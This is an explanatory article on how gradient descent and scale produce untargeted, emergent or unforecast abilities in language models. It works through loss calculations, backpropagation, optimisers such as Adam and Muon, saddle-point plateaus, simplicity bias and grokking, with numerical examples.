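# Gradient descent and why scaling a single training objective produces unexpected capabilities

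## How a language model is trained, and three ways an ability can be unexpected

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Such a model gets most of its abilities through one procedure, gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers in the direction that most quickly lowers its error in predicting text. The error measure includes no separate test of translation, arithmetic or programming, but large models learn all three, and some abilities seem to appear only above a certain size. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of it can be predicted.

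### Tokens, parameters and the transformer

The models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program first splits the text into tokens. In English, most tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is often split into smaller pieces. For example, a 12-word German title in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) becomes 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues).

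The network consists of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called parameters, then adds up the products and passes on the result. The parameters start out random, and training consists entirely of changing them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and current models range from under a billion to many trillions.

Nearly all large language models arrange their units in a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2), then passes the lists through a stack of layers (48 in the same model). In each layer, parts called attention heads select earlier tokens and mix information from them into the current token's list. A small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer,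 the transformer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the result with "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Answering a question works the same way. The training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

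### The loss

Gradient descent needs a single number to lower, and that number is the loss. For a language model it is the average, over all the predictions in a text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

The tokens of the text are w₁, w₂, …, T is the number of predictions, and p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) is the probability of the true next token given everything before it. If each word counts as one token, the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish" has seven predictions, because the first word has nothing before it. The probabilities for "all" and "the" below come from Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, and the other five are invented to complete the sum.

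| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| long | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| and | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| thanks | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| for | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalties add up to 8.21, and dividing by seven gives a loss of 1.17. If a small change to the parameters doubles the probability of "thanks" to 0.20, its penalty falls from 2.30 to 1.61, and the loss for the sentence falls to 1.07. The penalty is zero if the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and 6.9 if the probability is 0.001. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly the loss of an untrained network.

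Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the next token. Any text can therefore serve as training material, which lets developers train on trillions of tokens. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model receives the true preceding text at every position during training, regardless of what it predicted earlier. The average weights all tokens equally, so the "2" that completes "The square root of 4 is" counts as much as the last word of a cliché.

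### Scale, and the vocabulary of a training run

Scale covers three quantities: the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the computation spent on training, C. A common rule of thumb connects them: C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the network computes its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much again, so the total is two operations plus four. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.)

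*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which by this rule implies about 300 billion training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, over a hundred times as many as GPT-3.

The three quantities don't always rise together. Wei and colleagues point out that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train, so whether Gopher counts as larger depends on whether one compares parameters or computation.

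A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training, so researchers can later test the model as it was at that point. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different networks. A downstream task is a task other than the prediction task, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering exam questions, on which researchers test a model after training. Researchers often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question, and the parameters do not change during such a test.

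Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection. This produces a model that continues text, and developers then use post-training to shape how it answers and acts. They typically train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on human preferences between alternative responses, and then, by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. The distinction matters here because post-training, unlike next-token prediction, can directly reward a specific ability that developers have chosen.

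### Untargeted, emergent, unforecast

People who call a model's abilities unexpected, or "emergent", may be making quite different claims. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) collects a range of definitions, including a "tacit consensus in the media" that emergent abilities are the same thing as in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to perform a task. Three of the claims need to be considered separately, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

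An ability is untargeted if no part of the training objective names it or specifically rewards it. Such abilities are common. Thomas Woodside wrote in a 2024 explainer for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, "Every ability and internal property that a neural network attains is emergent". Programmers design the network's structure and the training algorithm, both fairly simple, but nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" takes an object. "Untargeted" is narrower than Woodside's "emergent" and doesn't cover every ability, since pretraining targets text prediction and post-training targets much more. But almost everything a user would call an ability is untargeted in pretraining.

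Developers can still plan for an untargeted ability by choosing training text with a task in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The objective was still next-token prediction, but OpenAI was presumably thinking of arithmetic when it included them.

An untargeted ability can also be predictable, as an example from the same report shows. Next-token prediction does not specifically target writing working computer programs. Yet OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The company registered its predictions before training had finished, and they were very accurate for that subset. The smaller models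 already had the ability in weaker form, since OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

The second claim compares models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They took the underlying idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, in which changes in quantity lead to changes in quality. The definition doesn't refer to the training objective, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) states explicitly that emergent abilities appear whether or not developers explicitly trained the models on them.

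An experiment with addition that Wei and colleagues include in their survey is a case in point. Nye and colleagues had trained models of different sizes directly on adding eight-digit numbers, with the intermediate steps written out. There was nothing untargeted about this; the training examples were sums. But writing out the steps helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more. What the smaller models lacked was the benefit of the written steps, and Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent when it starts to help only at some scale. The threshold is also tiny by the standards of GPT-3, so an emergent ability need not belong to the largest models of its day. (Whether such thresholds are real or come from the way researchers score the tests is a dispute of its own.)

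An ability is unforecast if the developers did not predict it before they trained the model. This depends on people's forecasting methods as well as on the networks, so it can change when somebody finds a better method, even if the networks stay the same. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the situation at the time as a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. Forecasters sometimes improve. Woodside reports that in 2021, researchers in a forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley badly underestimated how models would score on certain tasks a year later, but that their 2022 predictions for the following year were much more accurate.

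GPT-2's ability to translate French into English surprised Radford and colleagues because the training data contained almost no French, not because the ability jumped with model size. OpenAI had trained the model "simply to predict the next word", according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed web pages in languages other than English. When they checked, they found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte collection. The model still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5, but GPT-2 beat several earlier ones. Whether the ability was also emergent is harder to say, because Radford and colleagues report steady gains with model size across tasks, but also that models began to beat trivial methods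 at translation only once they were large enough.

It is easy to see how the three claims became confused. Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, then write that such abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This follows for the simplest extrapolation, because if the smaller models all fail, their scores don't show at what size models will start to succeed. But a finer measure of the same ability, or some sign inside the network, might give warning. Later in the paper, they also call the tasks unpredictable in the sense that pretraining does not explicitly include them, which is a point about what training targets. Jason Wei later separated the two ideas in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which lists being hard to predict from smaller models and not being specified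 by the trainer as distinct reasons why emergent abilities are notable.

An ability can also appear suddenly within a single training run, with no change in model size, and it may still be possible to forecast it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) covers 30 small transformers trained with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction, roughly the ability to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text, appeared at different times in different runs. A particular attention head formed first, and the time it formed predicted when induction would appear, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. The method depends on knowing which internal part forms before which ability, and so far the evidence for forecasting individual runs comes from small models.

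## How gradient descent turns prediction errors into changed parameters

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four ingredients of a training run: the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, and can record every parameter and every slope of the loss during training. It is hard to work out what a very long series of small parameter changes adds up to, even though each change comes from the same short procedure.

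### One training step

A step starts with the forward pass, in which the network computes next-token probabilities, which determine the loss. In the earlier example, the network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so the loss was 0.82.

Backpropagation then calculates, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇L. The slopes for the token scores are the easiest to find. Each equals the token's probability, with 1 subtracted only for the token that actually came next. Here they are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that", so the loss would fall if the score for "all" rose and the other three fell.

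The chain rule of calculus carries the slopes further back. If the loss changes twice as fast as a unit's output, and that output changes three times as fast as a parameter, then the loss changes six times as fast as the parameter. Backpropagation applies this layer by layer, from the last to the first. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, use the standard equations for a plain stack of layers:

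δₗ = σ′(zₗ) × Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁ and ∂L/∂Wₗ = δₗhₗ₋₁ᵀ

Wₗ is the table of weights in layer l, hₗ₋₁ holds the values arriving from the layer below, and zₗ holds the weighted sums that the layer's units compute from those values. Each unit passes its sum through the activation function σ, a simple curve with slope σ′. δₗ holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the sums in zₗ. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the value that came in through that weight times the entry in δₗ for the unit it feeds.

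One backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. Estimating these slopes by nudging one parameter at a time would take a separate forward pass for each, or 405 billion passes for Llama 3.1 405B.

The step ends with the update:

θ ← θ − η∇L

θ stands for all the parameters, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. A parameter with a negative slope goes up, one with a positive slope goes down, and steeper slopes produce larger changes.

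A network with two weights is small enough to show the whole step in a few lines. The first weight, a, multiplies the input, and the second, b, multiplies the result. The input and target are both 1, and the weights start at a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The loss is half the squared error, which theorists often prefer to the log penalty because it is easier to analyse.

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
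| Forward pass | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 | output 0.40 |
| Loss | ½ × (1 − 0.40)² | 0.18 |
| Slope for the output | 0.40 − 1 | −0.60 |
| Slope for b | −0.60 × 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Slope for a | −0.60 × 0.8 | −0.48 |
| Update of b, with η = 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Update of a | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.48 | 0.548 |
| New output | 0.548 × 0.83 | 0.455 |
| New loss | ½ × (1 − 0.455)² | 0.149 |

The slopes describe the loss only near the current weights, so the steps must be small. With a learning rate of η = 4 instead of 0.1, the same slopes would move the output to 4.84 and raise the loss from 0.18 to 7.37.

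### Random batches and Adam

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the entire training text for every update. Developers instead estimate it from a random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error.

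In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tried language model batches of up to 100 million tokens at NVIDIA. Pretraining on the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) would still take 155,000 updates at that size.

Developers also rarely apply the plain update rule. According to Khona and colleagues, the most common optimisers in language-model pretraining are variants of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its slope g and one of the squared slope. With the default settings in *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022), they are:

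m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Adam corrects both averages, m and v, for starting at zero, then changes the parameter by −η × m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one parameter has a steady slope of 0.001 and another a steady slope of 10. Plain gradient descent moves the second 10,000 times as far as the first, whereas Adam moves both by about η. If a slope keeps changing sign from batch to batch, m stays close to zero and the parameter hardly moves.

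This rescaling helps transformers in particular. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, attributes Adam's large advantage over SGD to strong differences in the loss's curvature between blocks of parameters. Because of these differences, a step size that suits one block may work badly for another.

Some recent models are trained with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it, and DeepSeek's model card lists it for the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4. In experiments by Khona and colleagues, Muon kept working at the largest batch sizes, where the usual variant of Adam got worse.

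### What the update rule leaves out

Even with these refinements, the rule depends on slopes of the loss at or near the network's current parameters, so an update strengthens whatever internal computation would lower the loss slightly from there. The rule contains no list of skills, no plan for acquiring them and no check on whether the network has acquired one.

Suppose a batch includes "The square root of 4 is 2". A weight tends to increase if a slightly higher value would have made "2" more probable. The update doesn't depend on whether the weight belongs to a computation that finds square roots or to one that recalls the phrase, though simplicity bias partly determines which of the two training produces. Each slope is also an average over the whole batch. If changing a weight would improve predictions of French text but worsen predictions of Python code, the weight moves in whichever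 direction lowers the average error, and some predictions may get worse.

Because gradient descent follows only the local slope, it has trouble learning computations that need several parts. For example, one part of a network might find a relevant earlier word, and a second part might use it to predict the next word. While the second part is almost absent, improving the first barely changes the output, so the slopes for the first part's parameters are close to zero. The same is true in reverse, so neither part can grow quickly until the other has grown.

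### How a smooth rule produces a sudden gain

The two-weight network is the simplest case of this problem. Let w = ab be the network's overall multiplier, s the target and ½(s − w)² the loss. If the steps are very small, the weights change almost continuously, and one can measure time t as the learning rate times the number of steps. The update rule then becomes:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

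Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback, and they point out that a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Weights that start equal therefore remain equal, and a² = b² = w. By the product rule:

dw/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − w) = 2w(s − w)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, where w₀ is the starting value:

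w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

It reaches half the target s when the second term in the denominator equals 1, at t = ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). Starting from w₀ = 0.001, this time is ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04 for a target of 4 and ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45 for a target of 1.

The table follows two such pairs of weights, which train side by side with separate inputs and outputs. The last column adds their losses.

| Time | w, target 4 | w, target 1 | Total loss |
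|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The total loss barely moves at first, drops steeply, almost levels off and then drops again. No outside event triggers either drop. By time 2, w has already grown fiftyfold, but the second pair has reached only about 5% of the target, so somebody who tested only that pair might wrongly conclude that the network was not learning that part of the task.

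The plateau comes from the small starting weights. When w = 0.001, a and b are each about 0.032, so backpropagation multiplies the error by about 0.032 to get each weight's gradient. For a target of 1, w grows at a rate of 0.002 at the start, compared with 0.5 when w = 0.5.

A network with a single weight can represent exactly the same functions as the one with a product of weights, but only the product network has a plateau. The single-weight network's equation is dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the start and, if it starts from zero, reaches half of any target at about t = 0.69.

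At a = b = 0 the plateau would last forever, because both slopes are zero even though the loss is not at its minimum. This is a saddle point, where the loss falls if both weights increase together but rises if one increases and the other decreases, like the ground at a mountain pass. A point with zero slopes is a local minimum only if no small change in any direction lowers the loss, which is a hard condition to meet in a network with billions of parameters. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) accordingly treats saddle points, rather than local minima, as the main obstacle in very high dimensions.

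### What carries over to real networks

The two-weight network is a tiny deep linear network, meaning a stack of layers without activation functions. Simon and colleagues report that larger networks of this kind share several features with ordinary networks, including many saddle points, sharp transitions and very different learning speeds for different parts of the task. But deep linear networks can compute only linear functions of their input, however many layers they have.

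The noise from random batches does not remove the plateaus. Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five independent components, and the network learned them from strongest to weakest. With random batches, the order stayed the same, but each component took longer to learn.

Rawal and DeWeese extended the analysis to networks with smooth activation functions. They asked how long such a network takes to leave the saddle point near zero if its first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. They proved that the time grows as follows when ε shrinks:

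| Layers with small starting weights | Time to leave the first plateau |
|---|---|
| 1 | roughly constant |
| 2 | proportional to log(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) |

The two-weight example belongs in the middle row, where making the starting weights ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount of time to the delay. The same change multiplies the delay by about ten with three small layers, and by about a hundred with four. Adding layers of ordinary size does not change these factors.

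The delay is also inversely proportional to Γ, which measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. Rawal and DeWeese tested the theory on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard small-image datasets. After they used a single condition to set one constant, the formula closely predicted the escape times for other targets and starting scales. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for random batches.

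But Γ can be zero even when the target is perfectly learnable. For example, if two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product, neither input alone correlates with the target. The theory does not predict how long the plateau lasts in such a case.

A result from Rawal and DeWeese limits how far the staircase in the two-pair example generalises. They studied networks with a single output number and found that a target's nonlinear features start to emerge together, in fixed proportions, during the first escape. Linear networks learn in separate steps only when the target has several independent directions. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so its target may have many such directions, but Rawal and DeWeese leave open what happens in networks with several outputs. Their theory also assumes squared-error loss and does not extend past the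 first escape.

Leaving a plateau may improve a model only temporarily. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) follows small networks for up to two million training steps. The networks pass through a plateau, stay near a good solution for a while, and then move to one that fits the 100 training examples too closely.

The starting scale matters as much as the architecture. If the pair with target 4 starts at w = 1 instead of 0.001, it reaches half the target at t = 0.14, with no visible plateau. Simon and colleagues show that scale also changes how a network with 200 hidden units learns. When they scaled its output down, the weights grew a lot and lined up with the features of the target, but when they scaled it up, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first case the rich regime and the second the lazy regime. Staged learning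 happens in the rich regime.

Large language models differ from all these examples in several ways. Transformers add each layer's input to its output, so a signal can bypass a layer whose weights are still small. Products of weight matrices remain inside the attention heads, however, so the feedback between weights does not disappear. (Experiments on plateaus in language models have to settle how much of it matters there.)

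The choice of optimiser can affect training time just as much. In the two-weight network with a target of 1 and η = 0.01, plain gradient descent needs about 350 steps to get halfway to the target from w = 0.001, and about 700 from w = 0.000001. Adam needs fewer than 75 from either start because it rescales the tiny slopes. Noisy batches reduce this advantage because the noise enlarges the average that Adam divides by.

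*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) shows how much the results of two optimizers can differ on transformers. SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them for each parameter, plateaued at a loss of about 5.1. Its parameters moved a total distance of only 0.26 between steps 2,000 and 2,400. With AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, they moved 24.9 in the first 600 steps, and the loss reached about 1.6 by step 4,000.

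## Which of many possible solutions training settles on

Two networks can have the same training loss and give very different answers on new inputs. A large network usually has enough parameters to fit its training examples in many ways, some of which amount to memorizing them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) starts from an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Image networks still learned all the labels, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required, but what they learned was useless for any other photograph. The puzzle is why the same kind of network usually learns something that works on new photographs when the labels are correct.

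Language models rarely fit their training text perfectly. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, far too many to store word for word. But each thing a model learns can still be either memorized or learned as a general rule. For example, a model may recall the square root of 4 as part of a phrase or compute it.

### Implicit bias and simplicity bias

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach certain solutions rather than others when all of them fit the training data equally well. It can arise in a model with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, which multiplies its two inputs by these weights and adds the results. If the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 5, any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 give zero loss, including (2, 1), (0, 5) and (100, −195).

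Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (2, 1). The slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so the two weights always change in the ratio 2 to 1. Of all the perfect solutions, (2, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, although the loss has no term for the size of the weights.

If we replace each weight with a product of two factors, as in the previous section's two-weight network, and start all four factors near zero, training ends close to (2.5, 0), even though the model can represent the same functions as before. The product that multiplies the larger input grows faster and removes the error before the other product has grown noticeably. Gradient descent on networks of this kind tends towards the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves many weights near zero.

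An explicit penalty changes what training minimises, whereas implicit bias only selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. Weight decay, the most common penalty, adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss or, in AdamW, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If λ = 0.5, the original model ends at about (1.82, 0.91) and outputs 4.55 instead of 5, so its weights are smaller but it fits the training example less well.

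Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. A network can learn simple patterns first and still end with a complicated solution, so the order of learning doesn't show whether the final solution is simple. Claims about simplicity bias also depend on the meaning of "simple", and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions that are not equivalent. A function might count as simple because its output varies slowly with the input, because a few hidden units can compute it, or because a list of its outputs compresses well.

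The amount of data can also change which pattern a network learns, as well as how accurately it learns it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 2,250 examples, after which the better rule does. In tests on partly artificial data, networks switched from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as ideal compressors, though this result may not hold more widely.

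### Why deep linear networks learn strong patterns first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the order in which networks without activation functions learn. It uses singular value decomposition to split the table of correlations between inputs and targets into patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each pattern trains independently and follows the two-weight equations with s as its target. Learning a pattern then takes time roughly proportional to 1/s.

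Take a network that has to learn seven facts about four living things. All four grow. The robin and the salmon move, and the oak and the daisy have roots. The robin flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the daisy has petals. The decomposition gives the following patterns, with half-learning times for a starting value of 0.001:

| Pattern | Strength s | Time to half-learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the four have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 |
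| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Robin versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak versus daisy | 1 | 3.45 |

A pattern is strong here if it accounts for many of the facts. At time 2.5 the network's score for "flies" is 0.51 for the robin, 0.38 for the salmon and 0.06 for the oak. The network has mostly separated animals from plants but has barely begun to separate the robin from the salmon.

Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on a larger version of this problem, with 32 items and 1,000 features arranged in a five-level tree. Their formula closely matched simulations of linear networks with small random starting weights. It also closely matched simulations of a network with a curved activation function, though they warn that this match probably depends on the task. They also found that a network with too few hidden units to learn every pattern learns only the strongest ones, so in this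 simple setting a larger network learns weak patterns that a smaller one never learns.

Theorists have since extended parts of this account to ordinary networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, and defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that when a deep network with small starting weights leaves its first plateau by the fastest route, a single pattern dominates the changes in its deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still described the full sequence of plateaus in deeper networks as an open problem.

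### What happens when the optimiser removes the order

The optimiser Muon provides a test of whether the order matters. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a set of patterns of different strengths and sets all the strengths to about 1, so a weak pattern gets as large a step as a strong one.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon that does this exactly and has no momentum. In a two-layer linear network, every pattern grows at the same rate, as t², until it reaches its target, so a pattern of strength s is complete at time √s. In the example above, the network would finish learning the differences within each pair at time 1, animals versus plants at 1.32 and the common features at 1.63. The weakest patterns finish first, and there are no plateaus. In a simplified transformer, idealised Muon also trains all the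 attention heads together, whereas gradient descent trains them one at a time.

It isn't obvious whether this does any harm. Earlier researchers had blamed simplicity bias for making networks rely on spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. An example is the mark that a particular scanner leaves on medical images. To see which optimiser makes networks rely less on such features, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel added in a position that revealed the digit. They then tested the networks on images without the extra pixel and on images where its position matched the wrong digit.

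With the standard pixel, SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than Muon did. At the end of training, the SGD network mostly followed the shape when the two disagreed, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter gave Muon the advantage instead, so neither optimiser is generally safer against spurious features. The likely explanation is that SGD first learns whichever feature is stronger, which helps if that feature is the shape and hurts if it is the pixel.

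In two further tasks, the examples shared a structure that a network might or might not learn. In the first, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats after training on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, it learned one common rule and handled the other 35 correctly. With idealised Muon, it reached the same training loss but memorised the 14 combinations separately. In the second, a two-layer transformer was trained to continue sequences that went round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The SGD version could continue sequences in steps of −2, which were absent from its training data, nearly as well as in steps of 2, while the Muon version did poorly.

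These experiments each took minutes on a single graphics card. They also compare Muon with SGD, which nobody yet knows how to use stably at the scale of large language models, so they don't show that a language model trained with Muon is worse than one trained with a practical alternative.

In practice, though, Muon works with random batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the noise in small batches can restore the order. For a single pattern, idealised Muon takes a step of +1 or −1, depending only on the sign of the slope. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and the batches add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The measured slope then has the right sign 54% of the time and the wrong sign 46%, so the average step is 0.08. If the true slope is 0.2, the sign is right 58% of the time and the average step is 0.16. On average, the step is again proportional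 to the slope, as in gradient descent.

The restored order is weaker than the original one. In the noisy two-layer case, a pattern's multiplier w grows at a rate proportional to √w × (s − w), compared with w × (s − w) under gradient descent. The square root speeds up early growth, so strong patterns still come first but the delays between them are shorter. Adding layers lengthens the delays.

Noise also changes which solution training settles on. In the example with target 5 and two products of weights, gradient descent ended near (2.5, 0). Idealised Muon with noise would end near (2.22, 0.56), according to the formula of Jacobs and Burkholz. When they trained a 20-layer network of such products to recover a rule with only five non-zero coefficients, full-batch training reached a low loss with the wrong coefficients. Training with small batches, or with full batches and artificial noise,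 recovered the right ones.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses, and took a lower value as a sign of a simpler solution. In an image transformer, the effective rank of one important part of the attention heads rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, making the batch four times as large raised total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate to match. The difference was larger than the variation between runs, but a change this small seems unlikely to explain much about what the model can do.

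Small batches do not guarantee a good outcome either. The Muon network that followed the bright pixel trained on batches of 64 images, and the one that memorised format combinations trained on batches of 14 examples. Large developers value Muon partly because it works with very large batches, which have the least noise.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a well-known apparent exception to the rule that networks learn simple patterns first. They trained small transformers to complete tables of modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, much as the hours do on a clock, so the addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network is trained on some of these entries and has to predict the rest, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol.

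In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of a modular division table. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to answer nearly all the test questions. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would probably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

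Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The algorithm they found in its weights uses trigonometry:

1. The network converts each of the numbers a and b into the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). This is like marking each number's position on five clock faces whose hands turn at different speeds.
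2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for the five values of k.

When c is the right answer, each cosine equals 1, so the right answer scores 5 if all five have equal weight. One value of k would not be enough in practice. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. With all five values, the same wrong answer scores only 1.40, compared with 5 for the right one.

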